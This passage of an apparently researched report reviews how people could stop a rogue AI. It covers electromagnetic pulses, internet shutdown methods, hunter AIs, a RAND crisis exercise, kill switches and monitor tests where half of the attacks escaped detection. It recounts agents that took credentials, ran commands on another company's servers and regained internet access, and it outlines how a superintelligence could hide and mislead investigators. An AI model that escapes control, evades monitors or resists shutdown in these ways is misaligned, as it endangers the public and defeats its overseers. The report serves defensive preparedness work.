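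A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about 150 explosions, spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover. Many computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it.

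The pulse would badly damage the power grids and communications that people need to stay alive and to fight the AI. It would look like an American first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might fire back. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover sooner than people did.

The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- *Routing.* Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of them are probably outside the United States, so Washington would have to take control of many foreign companies at once.
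- *The address book.* Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would fail about a day after a shutdown, once other computers' stored copies expired. But an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- *Cables and exchanges.* There are more than 1,500 places where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some.

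A shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of essential infrastructure. It might slow the AI's spread, but it wouldn't remove existing copies. People would have to find those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to release other programs against the rogue AI. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. Lawful access to whole data centres could give a hunter a large advantage, because the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

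But a hunter may be too slow if it has to wait for human permission, and could become a second rogue AI if it doesn't. Vermeer suspects it may be impossible to make a hunter both strong enough and reliably obedient. Even an off switch for digital vermin could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is most important. This conclusion is convincing, but it covers only responses that one country could carry out worldwide on its own. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting off particular data centres, and says that plans agreed with other countries in advance could make better responses possible.

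### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND has also studied how American officials might handle such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise first held in spring 2025. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

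The scenario begins after a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

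In the first half, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deploy forces quickly to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly work closely with China while preparing to fight it, so acting on a wrong guess could have prevented the right response.

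Whoever was responsible for the attack, participants wanted to strengthen the defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might control, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down.

In the second half, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise a response. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

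Most of what the participants wished for would have to exist before a crisis:

- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI and trace where it came from
- a list of systems to shut down, and arrangements with the companies that run them
- secure communications that don't depend on ordinary networks
- backup systems for food, health care and finance
- a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI
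- a detailed plan for the response

A role-play like this is a good way to find out which decisions people aren't ready to make. It can't show how likely the crisis is or whether their chosen response would have worked, because RAND's scenario determined what the AI could do. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario it had already spread around the world. Their difficulty in identifying the attacker is better evidence. About a year later, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though it had their logs.

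### What was ready by late 2026

Preparedness studies recommend much the same things as the RAND participants. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to agree on warning signs, decide in advance how to escalate an alarm, and rehearse. They also want governments to consider requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

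Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of lost control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to end. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, such as human extinction. Emergency plans are therefore most valuable for bounded loss of control. They also recommend giving each AI only the access its task requires, which would leave responders with fewer accounts and connections to cut off. They think plans would be needed even if alignment succeeded, because an AI with good goals can still malfunction.

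Gruetzemacher adds that accidents and hostile AIs need different plans. For accidents, such as trading programs that trigger each other, automatic circuit-breakers can work well, as they do on stock exchanges. They are fairly cheap and don't require anyone to make a decision during a crisis. A hostile AI would adapt to a fixed rule, so people need a series of increasingly drastic measures and officials with the authority to use them.

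By late 2026 companies were better prepared than governments. OpenAI had connected its monitors to an alarm that can call staff at any hour, and was writing rules on which behaviour should trigger a response and who could order one. In November the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its central halt system could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses AI to watch its models. When Anthropic tested monitoring with 40 specially designed attacks, half escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent uses, but this may not help if the agent has obtained others that nobody knows about.

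Governments had less in place. In the United States, several proposals in California and Congress would allow emergency shutdowns, but none had become law by late November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes them for not defining what evidence would justify a shutdown. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. When a member of parliament asked how departments were coordinating their preparations, a minister replied in March 2026 by citing the AI Security Institute's research (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

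Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to shut down a network or a power grid if they know that backups will still provide people with food, medicine and some electricity. But at present, data centres have some of the most dependable backup power, which makes an AI inside one harder to switch off.

### How fast each side can move

The known times are not strictly comparable, but they give an idea of the problem:

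| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Agents go from finding Hugging Face credentials to running commands on its servers | 30 hours |
| OpenAI gets the alert that leads it to stop the agents, after they regain internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI's staff begin to stop the tests after that alert | 5.5 hours |
| OpenAI's staff must now rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| Officials in RAND's story learn that AI agents are responsible | 1 week |
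| Most name lookups fail after a shutdown of the root servers | 1 day |
| An industry replaces a widely used cipher | 10 to 20 years |

The designers chose the week in RAND's story, so it doesn't measure how fast real officials would act. Still, faster shutdown procedures wouldn't have shortened the longest delay in July, which came before the alert, when nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening.

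A rogue AI could copy itself much faster than it could hack into new computers. If its weights took up a terabyte, a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If every copy then made another at the same speed, there would be more than 1,000 after a little over two hours. But the AI would soon run out of computers to run on, because a large model needs expensive specialised chips. Its spread is therefore likely to depend more on how many suitable computers it can break into or rent than on the speed of its connection.

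In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed using this dependence on chips by building advanced AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Officials could then stop an AI by refusing to renew the licence, even if they didn't know which building it was in. Scribner notes that versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and countries with access to the chips would have to cooperate. Replacing the chips already in use would also take years.

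### Which rogue AIs people could still stop

People can stop an AI that is still running on its developer's computers and isn't trying hard to hide. OpenAI did this in July. How much damage the AI does depends mostly on how soon somebody notices.

Humans could probably also stop a moderately capable AI in a known data centre, but in late 2026 American law might make them too slow. This delay is the easiest problem to fix, because a government could decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and make sure the order covers the backup generators.

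An AI that has copied itself to many computers is much harder to deal with. If it isn't much more capable than the defenders' own AIs, the defenders might limit its spread by finding copies faster than it makes new ones, much as security companies do with computer worms. They might never remove it completely, and the effort could be extremely expensive.

People probably could not stop a superintelligence that had waited until it was ready. It would know about these plans and could copy itself widely, mislead investigators and win over some of the people in charge before anyone saw an attack. People would have a chance only if it still needed them, for example to repair power stations or make new chips. They could then refuse the work, although they would suffer from the shortages too. Gruetzemacher recommends robots that stop without regular human authorisation. These could keep the AI dependent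 on people for longer, but people would have to build in the safeguard before the AI took control of the robots.
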